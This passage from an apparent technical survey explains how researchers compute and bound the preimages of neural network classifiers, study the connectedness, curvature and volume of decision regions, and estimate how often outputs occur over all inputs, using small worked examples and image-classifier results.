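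Adam and Likas tested the method on the iris data, which give four measurements for flowers of three species. For one flower of the species *versicolor*, in a network with two hidden units, petal length had a relevance of 0.70, sepal length 0.25, petal width 0.21 and sepal width 0. The network's output for *versicolor* would have stayed above 0.8 with any sepal width, but with only 30% of the possible petal lengths.

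The network misclassified one flower in the data. Adam and Likas found that each of its measurements lay outside the range that would have given the correct answer, and concluded that each value was incompatible with the other three. But the measurements of any misclassified flower must lie outside these ranges, since a measurement inside its range would mean that the network had classified the flower correctly. The ranges are useful for showing how far a measurement would have to move to correct the mistake, if moving it alone can do so.

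A network with eight hidden units gave very different maps of the same data. Sepal length and width had no relevance for any *setosa* flower, but they mattered more for *virginica* than they had in the smaller network, and the ranges of suitable values broke into fragments. The relevance scores describe how a particular network uses a feature, so they are poor evidence about which features distinguish the species. In another test, Adam and Likas added two features made of random numbers. The retrained network ignored them for most flowers, and the method correctly gave them little relevance.

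Adam and Likas also applied the method to all 784 pixels of MNIST digits, one pixel at a time, using a network with 100 hidden units and 96.9% test accuracy. Most of the relevant pixels lay on the digit or along its edges, but some were well away from it, which they did not explain. This may be partly because they usually looked for pixel values that kept the network's confidence at or above its original level, so even a tiny drop ruled a value out. By their formula, a black background pixel can get a relevance score of 1 even if brightening it lowers the confidence only very slightly.

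Varying one feature at a time also misses the effects of combinations. At the point (0, 0), the two-input network predicts class 0. Changing only x₂ never alters the prediction, so x₂ has a relevance of 0. Changing only x₁ alters it once x₁ exceeds 1/2, so x₁ has a relevance of 0.25. The network assigns class 1 to (0.2, 0.9), although changing either feature alone to its value there leaves the prediction at class 0. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the single-feature results that every input with x₁ below 1/2 is in class 0. All of the network's mistakes come from its use of x₂, even though x₂ has a relevance of 0 at this point.

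### Exact preimages

For piecewise linear networks, a program can find the exact preimage without using boxes. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, start with a flat-sided set of outputs and work backwards through the layers. If the linear part of a layer computes y = Wx + b, the output conditions Cy ≤ d become the input conditions

CWx ≤ d − Cb.

To undo the ReLU step, the program considers every combination of active and inactive units. An active unit's value equals its total, so conditions on the value also apply to the total. For an inactive unit, the program substitutes zero for the value in the conditions and requires only that the total is not positive.

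In the two-input example, class 1 requires the two ReLU values to add up to more than 1. Four combinations of units are possible:

| Active units | Condition for class 1 |
|---|---|
| Both | x₁ > 1/2 |
| Only the first | x₁ + x₂ > 1 |
| Only the second | x₁ − x₂ > 1 |
| Neither | 0 > 1, which is impossible |

The preimage is therefore a union of three polygons, one in each of the right, top and bottom triangles.

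The number of these combinations, called activation patterns, doubles with each added unit. Two layers of ten units can therefore produce up to about a million polyhedra, the many-dimensional equivalents of polygons. Forets and Schilling noticed that most of these sets were empty in networks with many units per layer, but a program still has to rule them out. The method that Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) present in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* also takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for large networks.

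Forets and Schilling trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units, to approximate the function x²/20 on inputs between −20 and 20. They then computed exactly which inputs make the network output a value between 100 and 105. The correct inputs are 44.72 to 45.83 and the matching negative values. For the network, they were 68.46 to 71.48 and −80.88 to −77.35. The network still had one positive and one negative range, but both were far from the correct ones and no longer symmetrical. Forets and Schilling also proved that the network never outputs zero or a negative number, because the preimage of those outputs was empty.

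Probably no efficient method can find the exact preimage for every network. Verification means checking whether all inputs in a given box lead to permitted outputs. *PREMAP* notes that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so it is NP-hard even though a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. Finding the exact preimage is at least as hard, because the network passes verification exactly when the forbidden outputs have an empty preimage in the box.

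### Bounding the preimage from inside and outside

*PREMAP* avoids the full enumeration by calculating two approximations. The under-approximation contains only inputs that lead to the chosen outputs, and the over-approximation contains all such inputs and possibly others. Both consist of polytopes, which are bounded polyhedra.

The method replaces each uncertain ReLU with a pair of straight lines. If a unit's total t can range from a negative number l to a positive number u within the box, then

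αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. If the total cannot change sign, the unit is already linear and needs no approximation. The program combines these lines, layer by layer, into a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the output. Where the lower bound satisfies the output condition, the network must satisfy it too, which gives the under-approximation. The upper bound gives the over-approximation in the same way.

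These bounds keep track of the inputs, so x₂ can cancel out. On the box from the interval example, both units are always active, and the program gets the correct range of [0.2, 1] without any cuts. On the whole square, each total ranges from −2 to 2. With α = 1 for both units, the lower bound is

z ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1.

This guarantees class 1 in the rectangle where x₁ exceeds 1/2, which has an area of 1. The true preimage has an area of 1.25, so the *coverage*, the approximation's volume divided by the preimage's, is 0.8. The upper bound, z ≤ x₁ + 1, excludes almost nothing, so the over-approximation is the whole square, with a coverage of 3.2.

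The missing fifth of the preimage consists of two triangles where x₁ is below 1/2 but the network predicts class 1. These triangles contain every mistake the network makes. An approximation that covers most of the preimage can therefore miss the inputs that a user most wants to find.

To improve an approximation, the program adjusts the α values to increase the volume of an under-approximation or reduce the volume of an over-approximation. It then finds the part of the box with the largest gap between the approximation and the preimage, splits that part in two and repeats the calculation. It can split by an input's range or by whether a ReLU unit is active. Splitting on both units in the example gives the exact preimage. A user can stop the program at any time and still have a valid approximation.

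*PREMAP* compares this method with an exact one on the tasks of choosing a parking space from a car's position and avoiding aircraft collisions. The target coverage was at least 0.9 for under-approximations and at most 1.1 for over-approximations.

| Task | Method | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Exact | 13 | 1 | 53 minutes |
| Parking | Under-approximation | 4 | 0.945 | 1.1 seconds |
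| Parking | Over-approximation | 4 | 1.081 | 1.1 seconds |
| Aircraft | Exact | 131 | 1 | 106 minutes |
| Aircraft | Under-approximation | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 seconds |
| Aircraft | Over-approximation | 1 | 1.041 | 1.0 seconds |

The parking network has only two inputs and 20 hidden units, so the exact method became slow at a very small size.

For MNIST, each box surrounded one image and limited how far any pixel could change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network had six layers of 100 units. The program searched for versions of the image that the network still classified correctly, with a target coverage of 0.75.

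| Largest pixel change | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 seconds |
| 0.07 | 40 | 0.756 | 29 seconds |
| 0.08 | 290 | 0.751 | 218 seconds |
| 0.09 | 563 | 0.751 | 366 seconds |

Going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the box by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or more than 10⁵², but the method still takes less than a minute because it splits units instead of pixels. It also uses each split to tighten the bounds throughout the network. Without this step, coverage at 0.09 reached only 0.165.

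The program also let the pixels in a small patch of the image take any value. A 3 by 3 patch at the centre was easy, but with a 4 by 4 patch the coverage was only 0.427 after more than eight minutes. With a 7 by 7 patch in the corner, coverage reached 0.861 in six seconds. *PREMAP* suggests that central pixels influence the output more and leave more units uncertain.

*PREMAP* proves that every input in its polytopes leads to the chosen output, but it estimates coverage from random samples. On one MNIST box with changes of up to 0.04, a leading verification program failed to reach an answer, while *PREMAP* reported 100% coverage with two polytopes in three seconds. The network classifies every input in those polytopes correctly, but the samples could have missed a small gap outside them that contains an adversarial example.

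### Faster approximations for larger images

The original program splits the unit that divides its random samples most evenly. PREMAP2, released by Björklund and colleagues in 2025, instead tends to split units whose straight-line bounds are especially loose, since splitting them removes more of the error. It also skips slow calculations that, judging by the samples, are probably unnecessary, and draws new samples when a part of the box has too few. For most tasks, 2,000 samples were enough to estimate volumes with 90% confidence intervals less than one percentage point wide.

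On a simulated lunar lander control task, the original program reached a coverage of 0.488 in ten minutes when it split units, while PREMAP2 reached the target of 0.75 in 30 seconds.

Björklund and colleagues then tested three-colour images of traffic signs, each 32 by 32 pixels. They let the program fill a rectangular patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels with any colours. The table shows how often each method reached a coverage of 0.9 within ten minutes. ProbSpec, another recent method, splits only the ranges of the inputs.

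| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |

Many of these tasks needed no splitting. On the harder ones, ProbSpec finished about 5%, while PREMAP2 finished 79% for the fully connected network and 68% for the convolutional one. Convolutional networks are harder because they have so many units, with 28,800 in the first layer of this one.

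The size of a preimage can also help to explain a prediction. A common method covers part of an image with grey and checks whether the class changes, but the result may depend on the choice of grey. Björklund and colleagues instead estimated what share of all possible patches would leave the class unchanged, and repeated this across the image. When they tested the method on pictures made of one traffic sign and three unrelated photographs, the areas it highlighted were always in the quarter with the sign. For about a fifth of the explanations, however, the program found no patch that changed the class, so it could not rank the areas by this measure. The calculation may take up to ten minutes for each patch position, whereas popular explanation methods take at most a few seconds per image.

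### Explanations written as formulas

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (November 2025) describes part of a preimage with a logical formula. It defines a space explanation of class c as a formula that is true only for inputs the network assigns to c. The formula therefore under-approximates the preimage, but the region it describes can have any shape.

The method starts with one input and its predicted class. A program called a solver proves that two statements contradict each other. The first is that the input has these values, and the second is that the network gives it some other class. The solver then uses the proof to build a *Craig interpolant*, a formula that follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and contains only the variables they share, which here are the network's inputs. The interpolant is true of the original input and usually of many others,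 all with the same predicted class.

For the input (0.2, 0.9) in the two-input example, one valid interpolant is

x₁ + x₂ > 1.

The first ReLU term is at least x₁ + x₂ and the second is never negative, so this condition guarantees a positive score. The condition also helps explain the mistake because it shows that a high x₂ can make up for a low x₁, a trade-off that a separate interval for each feature could not express.

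The method took little time on three networks with one or more hidden layers:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Inequalities in a typical formula | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 seconds |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40 | 46 | 0.34 seconds |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10 seconds |

For heart attack risk, the formulas captured a relationship between age and cholesterol that closely followed the decision boundary. An older interval-based method kept about a fifth of the features fixed at their original values, while the formulas allowed all of them to vary. Neither kind of explanation consistently covered all the inputs that the other did.

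A formula with 51 inequalities is still hard to read. Removing every unnecessary inequality cut the average to about five for heart attack risk, but took 12 seconds per patient. The same simplification exceeded a two-hour limit on the obesity data, and even a quicker, partial version exceeded it on MNIST. Running times stayed fairly stable as images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, but rose steeply as the network went from one hidden layer to four.

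### What sizes are practical

What these programs can handle depends less on the total number of inputs than on how many inputs vary, how far they vary, and how many units can switch on or off as a result. If every input varies over a wide range, the programs can in practice handle only a handful of inputs, as in small control systems. They can handle images by fixing most pixels or allowing only small changes. In the traffic sign tests, each patch varies 27 to 108 of the 3,072 inputs.

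The MNIST tests vary all 784 pixels, but by no more than 0.09 in either direction, so the largest box of inputs fills less than one part in 10⁵⁸³ of the input space. A space explanation can extend much farther from its starting image, but readers cannot tell from its formula how much of the preimage it leaves out. The current programs cannot handle transformers, which Björklund and colleagues list as future work.

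## The shape of decision regions and their boundaries

Researchers can study the shape of a decision region without computing the whole region. They have asked whether a region is in one piece, whether it has holes, how sharply its boundary bends and how large the boundary is.

### Connected, simply connected and convex

A region is *connected* if any two of its points have a continuous path between them inside the region. It is *simply connected* if it is connected and every closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. A *convex* region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every convex region is simply connected, but some simply connected regions, such as a horseshoe, are not convex. A flat ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point.

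In the two-input example, the class 1 region is shaped like a horseshoe. The points (0.05, 1) and (0.05, −1) belong to it, each with a score of 0.05, but their midpoint, (0.05, 0), scores −0.9 and belongs to class 0, so the region is not convex. It is simply connected, since a path around the right-hand side of the square joins the two points inside the region and the region has no hole. The correct region for class 1 is a rectangle, which is convex.

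Topology studies the properties of a shape that stay the same when it is stretched or bent, such as its number of pieces and holes. The network's class 1 region has the same topology as the correct region, even though the network misclassifies some inputs.

### How width limits the regions

The width of a layer is its number of units. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region of a network is connected under three conditions:

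- No hidden layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it.
- The activation is continuous, always increasing and able to produce any real number.
- The weight table of every hidden layer has the highest rank possible for its size.

The proof works backwards through the network. In the last hidden layer, the values that give class k the largest logit satisfy linear inequalities, so they form a convex set. Undoing the activation deforms this set continuously. Undoing a linear layer does the same and also extends the set along the layer's null directions. A connected set stays connected through each of these steps.

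If a network breaks one of the conditions, its regions may be disconnected. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network with two inputs, a layer of one unit, and then a layer of two. One of its classes contains the inputs with x₁ + x₂ above 2 or below −4, and a strip of the other class separates the two parts. ReLU does not meet the second condition, because it gives zero for every negative number. Nguyen and colleagues also found a disconnected region in a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each.

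A weaker rule still holds for ReLU networks. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region extends infinitely far. Such a network cannot enclose a class inside a ball. The rule applies to the two-input example, which has two hidden units, and both of its regions reach the edge of the square.

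To test the rule, Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks to separate two spheres, one inside the other, with 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs. Networks whose layers were as wide as the input never reached 100% test accuracy. With one more unit per layer, some networks did, but several of the larger set-ups failed in all 100 attempts.

The rule had no visible effect on real images. Networks much narrower than their 784 inputs classified every training image correctly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten letters. One reason may be that pixel values have a limited range. Two pieces of a region can each extend beyond that range without meeting inside it, so a narrow network can still have separate pieces among the possible images.

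A narrow network may also connect inputs that should be apart. Nguyen and colleagues made a data set by rotating one image of the digit 1. One class contained rotations of up to 5 degrees either way and the other 15 to 20 degrees either way, so the correct region for the second class had two separate parts. They trained a network with 784 hidden units and leaky ReLU activations, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. By the theorem, the two parts then had to be connected. They found a path between the parts through a slightly altered image of a nearly upright 1, and the network confidently misclassified the nearly upright images along it.

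They concluded that a network should have at least one layer wider than its input. The experiment did not show that a wider network would avoid such bridges. An ImageNet classifier had similar bridges even though it uses ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

### Paths between images

That classifier was CaffeNet, which Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, used to test whether decision regions are connected in practice. Their program looks for a path between two images with the same predicted class:

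1. Average the two images. If the network gives the average another class, make the smallest change that restores the original class.
2. Draw straight lines from this middle image to both ends, and check the class at points along them.
3. If any point has the wrong class, repeat the procedure on each half of the path.

Fawzi and colleagues ran three tests, each with 1,000 pairs of images. In the first, they paired an ordinary image with another ordinary image. In the second, they paired it with an image of something else that they had altered to fool the network, and in the third, with random noise altered in the same way. The program found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight. The region for "puma" therefore connected photographs of pumas to images that looked nothing like pumas.

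The regions were not convex. A random blend of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed in the "ship" region. Each image had such a line to at least 220 others, and chains of these lines connected all the images. The paper calls the region star-shaped, but the chains do not show this, because a star-shaped region needs one centre from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the region.

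Checking sampled points along a path can miss a thin layer of another class between two samples. In a ReLU network, calculating the exact linear segments along the path would remove this risk. The choice of images leaves a larger uncertainty, because a path shows only that its two ends lie in the same connected part of the region. The region could have other parts that contain none of the tested images.

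### Where the boundary bends

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the curvature of the boundary. For two classes i and j, let F = fᵢ − fⱼ, so that the boundary between them lies where F is zero. The curvature at a boundary point, in a direction v that runs along the boundary, is

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where H is the table of second derivatives of F. A flat boundary has a curvature of zero. A boundary shaped like a sphere of radius r has a curvature of size 1/r in every direction.

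One study measured the curvature of the decision boundary for two convolutional networks, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, which were largely the same from image to image. Along directions calculated from 100 training images, the boundary was also strongly curved near images outside the training set.

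The 200 shared directions in which the decision boundary curves most help explain why small, deliberate changes to an image fool a network, while straight lines between images of the same class rarely leave that class. The table gives the fraction of a change's length that lies in those directions.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 25% | 25% |
| Difference between two images | 10% | 9% |
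| Adversarial change | 64% | 60% |

A straight line between two images follows their difference, so it mostly avoids the directions in which the decision boundary curves, whereas adversarial changes mostly follow those directions.

The decision boundary's curvature near ordinary images was negative more often than positive. The sign depends on which side of the boundary the image is on, so it reverses when the image crosses. Fawzi and colleagues used this reversal to detect images that a very small adversarial change had pushed across the boundary.

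In a ReLU network, the formula gives zero inside each linear region because a linear function's second derivatives are zero. The boundary bends only at the walls between regions. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) measures this bending by the angle between neighbouring flat pieces of the boundary. In the two-input example, the score's gradient and the boundary both turn by 45 degrees between the right triangle and the top one.

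### Paths on which the network stays confident

A path through input space can stay in one class while the network's confidence falls very low. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths on which the loss stays low throughout. They borrowed the idea from research on weights, where low-loss paths often join the results of separate training runs, but they kept the weights fixed and varied the input.

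They started with two ImageNet photographs that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, classified with almost no loss. They evaluated 1,000 points on the straight line between the photographs and picked the one with the highest loss. They then used gradient descent to move that point to where the loss was lower, allowing it to move only at right angles to the line and keeping it close to where it began. The new path ran straight from one photograph to the adjusted point, then straight to the other photograph. If the loss was still too high anywhere on this path, they repeated the procedure on each segment.

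The loss on the finished paths stayed below 0.001, so the network gave the class a probability of at least 99.9%. The detour was small, changing no pixel of the adjusted image by more than about 5% of the brightest pixel's value.

Low-loss paths also connected adversarial examples to ordinary images, but these paths needed more detours. Vrabel and colleagues examined straight lines between 5,000 pairs of ordinary images and 5,000 pairs that included an adversarial example. Between two ordinary images of the same class, the probability of that class typically fell to 63% of its value at the less certain end. When one image was an adversarial example, it fell to 0.5%. This agrees with the steep drops that Balasubramanian and colleagues saw on lines to ordinary adversarial examples.

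Vrabel and colleagues used the difference to build a detector. For a strong attack on CIFAR-10 images, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the best other detector. It was right only 69.8% of the time for the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Another detector reached 99.6% on that attack.

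### Connections before training

Vrabel and colleagues also found a low-loss path in an untrained network, a randomly initialised ResNet-18. Because this network classifies no real photographs with low loss, they started from noise and adjusted it until the network assigned it to the chosen class with near certainty. They made two such inputs and joined them by a path of four straight segments with a loss below 0.001 throughout. They could not repeat this with GoogLeNet because the search for suitable inputs failed.

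They propose an explanation from percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed gaps in a material link up. They divide the input space into cubes so small that the output barely changes inside any of them, and label each cube by its output. They assume that each cube has the desired label with probability p, independently of the others. On a flat square grid, the labelled cells form one huge cluster only if p exceeds about 0.59. The threshold is much lower in high dimensions because each cube has more neighbours. With 3,072 inputs, a cube shares a face with 6,144 others. Even if only one cube in 1,000 has the desired label, each cube has about six neighbours with that label, so a path through such cubes has many ways to continue.

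Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is unrealistic. The cubes are small so that the output changes little from one to the next, which makes the labels of neighbouring cubes strongly related. Vrabel and colleagues expect this relationship to help paths form, but they have not proved it and call the result a conjecture. The argument also covers only networks with random weights.

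### Filling loops

Paths cannot show whether a region has a hole that a loop can wind around. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested this by trying to fill loops with surfaces. A loop can shrink to a point inside a region exactly when some continuous surface, possibly a crumpled one, fills it without leaving the region. Their program works as follows:

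1. Choose four images with the same predicted class and join them in a ring, using the path-finding method of Fawzi and colleagues. The ring stays fixed from then on.
2. Stretch a patch between the four images by blending them.
3. Accept the patch if every point on a grid across it has the right class. Also accept it if its four corners have the right class and lie very close together.
4. Otherwise, cut the patch into four. If a new corner inside the ring has the wrong class, change it slightly until it has the right one. Return to step 3 with each smaller patch.
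5. Stop after 14 rounds of cutting. If any patch has still not passed, the loop is unresolved.

For corners z₀₀, z₁₀, z₀₁ and z₁₁, the points of a patch are

Q(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)z₀₀ + u(1 − v)z₁₀ + (1 − u)v z₀₁ + uv z₁₁,

with u and v between 0 and 1. "Very close" in step 3 means a typical difference of at most half a brightness level per pixel.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested six ImageNet classifiers with one loop for each of the 1,000 classes. The program filled all 6,000 loops and never needed more than ten rounds.

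| Network | Loops filled | Filled by the first patch | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,197 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The number of patches is a poor measure of how complicated a region is. For about a fifth of the classes in two of the networks, joining the same four images in a different order changed whether the first patch was enough.

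To check that their test could fail, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a flat ring in two of its 3,072 dimensions and unbounded in the others. The program left a loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level. At a quarter of a level or less, it filled the loop and missed the hole.

The 6,000 successes do not prove that the regions are simply connected, because the program checks separate points and a strip of another class could pass between them. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of the finished surfaces more densely, six of 8,450 points had the wrong class, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small. These points do not prove that a hole exists either, since a slightly different surface might avoid them. Proving that a region is simply connected would also require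 covering every possible loop, and Swaminathan and Akgün tested one per class.

Even a proof that a "ship" region is simply connected would not rule out many enclosed pockets of "car" inside it. In a plane, a loop around a missing disc cannot shrink to a point. In three dimensions, a loop can slip over a missing ball, although a missing rod of infinite length would still block it. With 3,072 inputs, an obstacle must extend through at least 3,070 dimensions to block a loop.

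### What training adds

The untrained ResNet-18 has low-loss paths even though it has learned nothing, so finding such paths in a trained network is not evidence of what that network has learned. But a high-dimensional input space does not guarantee these paths. In Nguyen and colleagues' network, a strip separates two parts of a class, and those parts would stay disconnected even if the network had thousands of extra inputs that it ignored. The ring with a known hole also keeps its hole in 3,072 dimensions. The connections must therefore depend on the kinds of functions networks compute, as well as on the number of inputs.

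Training seems to make the regions easier to cross. Vrabel and colleagues found that the loss on straight lines between artificial inputs fell early in training, but later levelled off and became more variable. Swaminathan and Akgün compared trained and random networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 in the random ones. The first patch had the right class at about 82% of its points in trained networks and 7% in random ones.

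One of the random networks gave all 10,000 test images the same class, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each logit's average before choosing the class. This made the predictions more varied but also changed the regions, so the comparison was not quite like for like. The unresolved loops might also have had fillings that the program could not find within its limits.

Neither property shows that a network has learned the right classes. The "goose" region that Balasubramanian and colleagues explored was connected to images that looked exactly like terriers. In the two-input example, both the network's class 1 region and the correct one are simply connected, but the network's boundary has a length of about 2.41 instead of 2.

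### Measuring the amount of boundary

With n inputs, a decision boundary usually has n − 1 dimensions. Its *volume* is its size in those dimensions, which is a length for two inputs and an area for three. A more complicated boundary should have a larger volume, but measuring that volume directly is impractical with thousands of inputs.

Burfitt and colleagues instead measure a thin layer around the boundary, which contains every input within a distance ε of it. They rely on a formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a smooth boundary and a small enough ε, the volume of the layer is

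V(ε) = 2ε · (k₀ + ε²k₂/3 + ε⁴k₄/15 + …),

where k₀ is the volume of the boundary and the other k's depend on its curvature. When ε is very small, the curvature terms hardly matter, and V(ε) is about 2ε times the boundary's volume.

In the two-input example, an ε of 0.01 gives a strip with an area of about 0.048, or 1.2% of the square. Of 100,000 random points in the square, about 1,200 would fall in the strip, compared with about 1,000 with the correct boundary.

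Counting random points like this is a Monte Carlo method. If the true share is P and the program takes N points, the typical error is √(P(1 − P)/N), which does not depend on the number of inputs. In the example, the typical error is about 0.03 percentage points.

For a neural network, the program must also check whether a point lies within ε of the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues try the fast gradient sign method with a step of size ε. If the step changes the class, the point is in the layer. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the method tends to underestimate the layer's volume. It works especially badly far from the boundary in networks trained for a long time, where the gradient may be too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

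They propose measuring the boundary in three places:

- among all possible images
- around the training images, within a fixed change per pixel
- between classes, around the points where straight lines between training images of different classes cross the boundary

The measurements among all possible images were too noisy to be useful, so Burfitt and colleagues report the other two. They trained ten networks at each of several rates of *dropout*, which switches off random units during training to discourage overfitting, and compared the boundary volumes with test accuracy.

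| Networks | Data | Volume around training images | Volume between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Smallest at or slightly below the most accurate dropout rate | Generally rises with dropout |
| Fully connected | MNIST | Smallest near the most accurate rate | Rises or falls, depending on the training method |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | Falls throughout | Largest near the most accurate rate |
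| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Changes direction several times | Three dips near three peaks in accuracy |

Convolutional networks with less boundary around the training images were more accurate, which fits the idea that simpler functions generalise better. The fully connected networks had no single pattern. Burfitt and colleagues point out that the best accuracy still fell near a turning point in one of the two volumes. But with two noisy curves, this could easily be a coincidence, and nobody could have predicted from the MNIST results which curve would turn on Fashion-MNIST, or in which direction.

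### Distances and persistent homology

*Persistent homology* is a general tool from topology for finding pieces and holes in data. It starts with a sample of points and grows a ball around each one. As the balls overlap, clusters merge, and holes appear and later fill in. Features that last over a wide range of radii probably belong to the underlying shape, and short-lived ones are probably noise. Burfitt and colleagues mention a version for labelled data that has helped researchers choose between models when the data have few dimensions.

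The method depends on differences in distance, and these become relatively small in high dimensions. Suppose a program picks two random points in a cube whose inputs run from 0 to 1. The squared distance is a sum of n squared differences that average 1/6 each, so the distance is about √(n/6). Its standard deviation stays near 0.24 however large n is. With two inputs, distances average 0.52 and vary a great deal. With 3,072 inputs, they average 22.6 and nearly all lie within 3% of that. For a fixed number of random points, the ratio

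(largest distance − smallest distance) / smallest distance

approaches zero as n grows. This effect is called *concentration of distances*. When all distances are nearly equal, the balls all meet at nearly the same radius, and no feature lasts much longer than the others.

Distances between real images vary more than distances between random points. By Burfitt and colleagues' calculation, the two CIFAR-10 training images farthest apart are about 11 times as far apart as the two closest. Noise can still hide the images' structure. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) proves that when every coordinate contains independent noise, the distances between points come to depend mainly on the noise as the number of dimensions grows. The holes and clusters that persistent homology finds then no longer match those of the original data.

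For example, suppose data lie on a ring of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without noise, neighbouring points could be almost touching, while opposite points would be 2 apart. With noise, neighbours would be about 3.9 apart and opposite points about 4.4.

Boundary volume avoids this problem because it needs only very short distances and a count of random points. However, it gives no information about pieces or holes, since two boundaries with the same volume can divide the input space into different numbers of regions.

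## How often each output occurs over all possible inputs

A network's output distribution is the share of all possible inputs that produce each output. A program can estimate it by running the network on random inputs and counting how often each output occurs.

### The output distribution of a small network

For inputs that vary continuously, the share of inputs with an output between a and b is an integral:

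P(a < z < b) = ∫ μ(x) dx, over all x with a < f(x) < b.

As before, μ(x) is the weight of input x. Under *uniform* weighting, every input has the same weight, so each share in the two-input example is an area divided by the square's area, 4.

The score is −1 throughout the left triangle, which contains a quarter of all inputs. The other inputs have scores z between −1 and 1 with a density of (3 − z)/8, so low scores are more common than high ones. The network assigns 5/16 of the square to class 1, while the correct rule assigns 1/4.

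These shares depend on the weighting of the inputs. The table compares the shares under uniform weighting with those in a data set where x₂ is always 0 and only x₁ varies.

| Score | Uniform over the square | x₂ always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly −1 | 25% | 50% |
| Between −1 and 0 | 43.75% | 25% |
| Above 0 (class 1) | 31.25% | 25% |

With x₂ fixed at 0, the network assigns the correct share of inputs to class 1. When all inputs are weighted equally, that share is too large, so some predictions must be wrong. A correct share doesn't guarantee correct predictions, because a network can assign the right number of inputs to a class even when some of them belong to another class.

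### Why plain sampling misses rare outputs

Plain sampling draws n random inputs and counts how often each output occurs, as in the Monte Carlo estimate of boundary size. An output with probability p appears about np times, so about 3,125 of 10,000 random points in the square would fall in class 1, with a standard deviation of about 46.

Counting how often an output occurs in n random inputs fails to estimate its probability p when the output is rare. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count is almost always zero when p is much smaller than 1/n, so a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ looks the same as one of 10⁻²⁰.

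For images, almost every output of interest is rare in this sense. A billion random 28 by 28 images would all look like static, and their outputs would probably fall in a narrow range. The sample could not be used to estimate how many images produce any output outside that range.

### The Wang–Landau method

Physicists have a similar problem. A physical system, such as a grid of tiny magnets, can be in an enormous number of configurations, each with an energy. The *density of states* is the number of configurations that have a given energy, and its logarithm is the entropy at that energy. Liu and colleagues treat an image as a configuration and its logit as the energy, which makes the density of states an output distribution under uniform weighting. (The density of states in *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) is a different quantity, because it counts settings of the weights instead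 of inputs.)

In 2001 Wang and Landau published a method for estimating a density of states that nobody knows in advance. Applied to a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Divide the possible outputs into bins. For each bin, keep a running estimate S of the logarithm of the number of inputs in it, and a count H of visits. Set both to zero.
2. Start from some input x and propose a small random change, such as a new value for one pixel. Call the result x′.
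3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, exp(S(x) − S(x′))), where S(x) is the current estimate for the bin that contains the output of x. Otherwise stay at x.
4. Add a fixed amount δ to S for the current bin, and add 1 to its H.
5. When the visits are spread roughly evenly over the bins, halve δ, set H back to zero and continue from step 2 with the same S.

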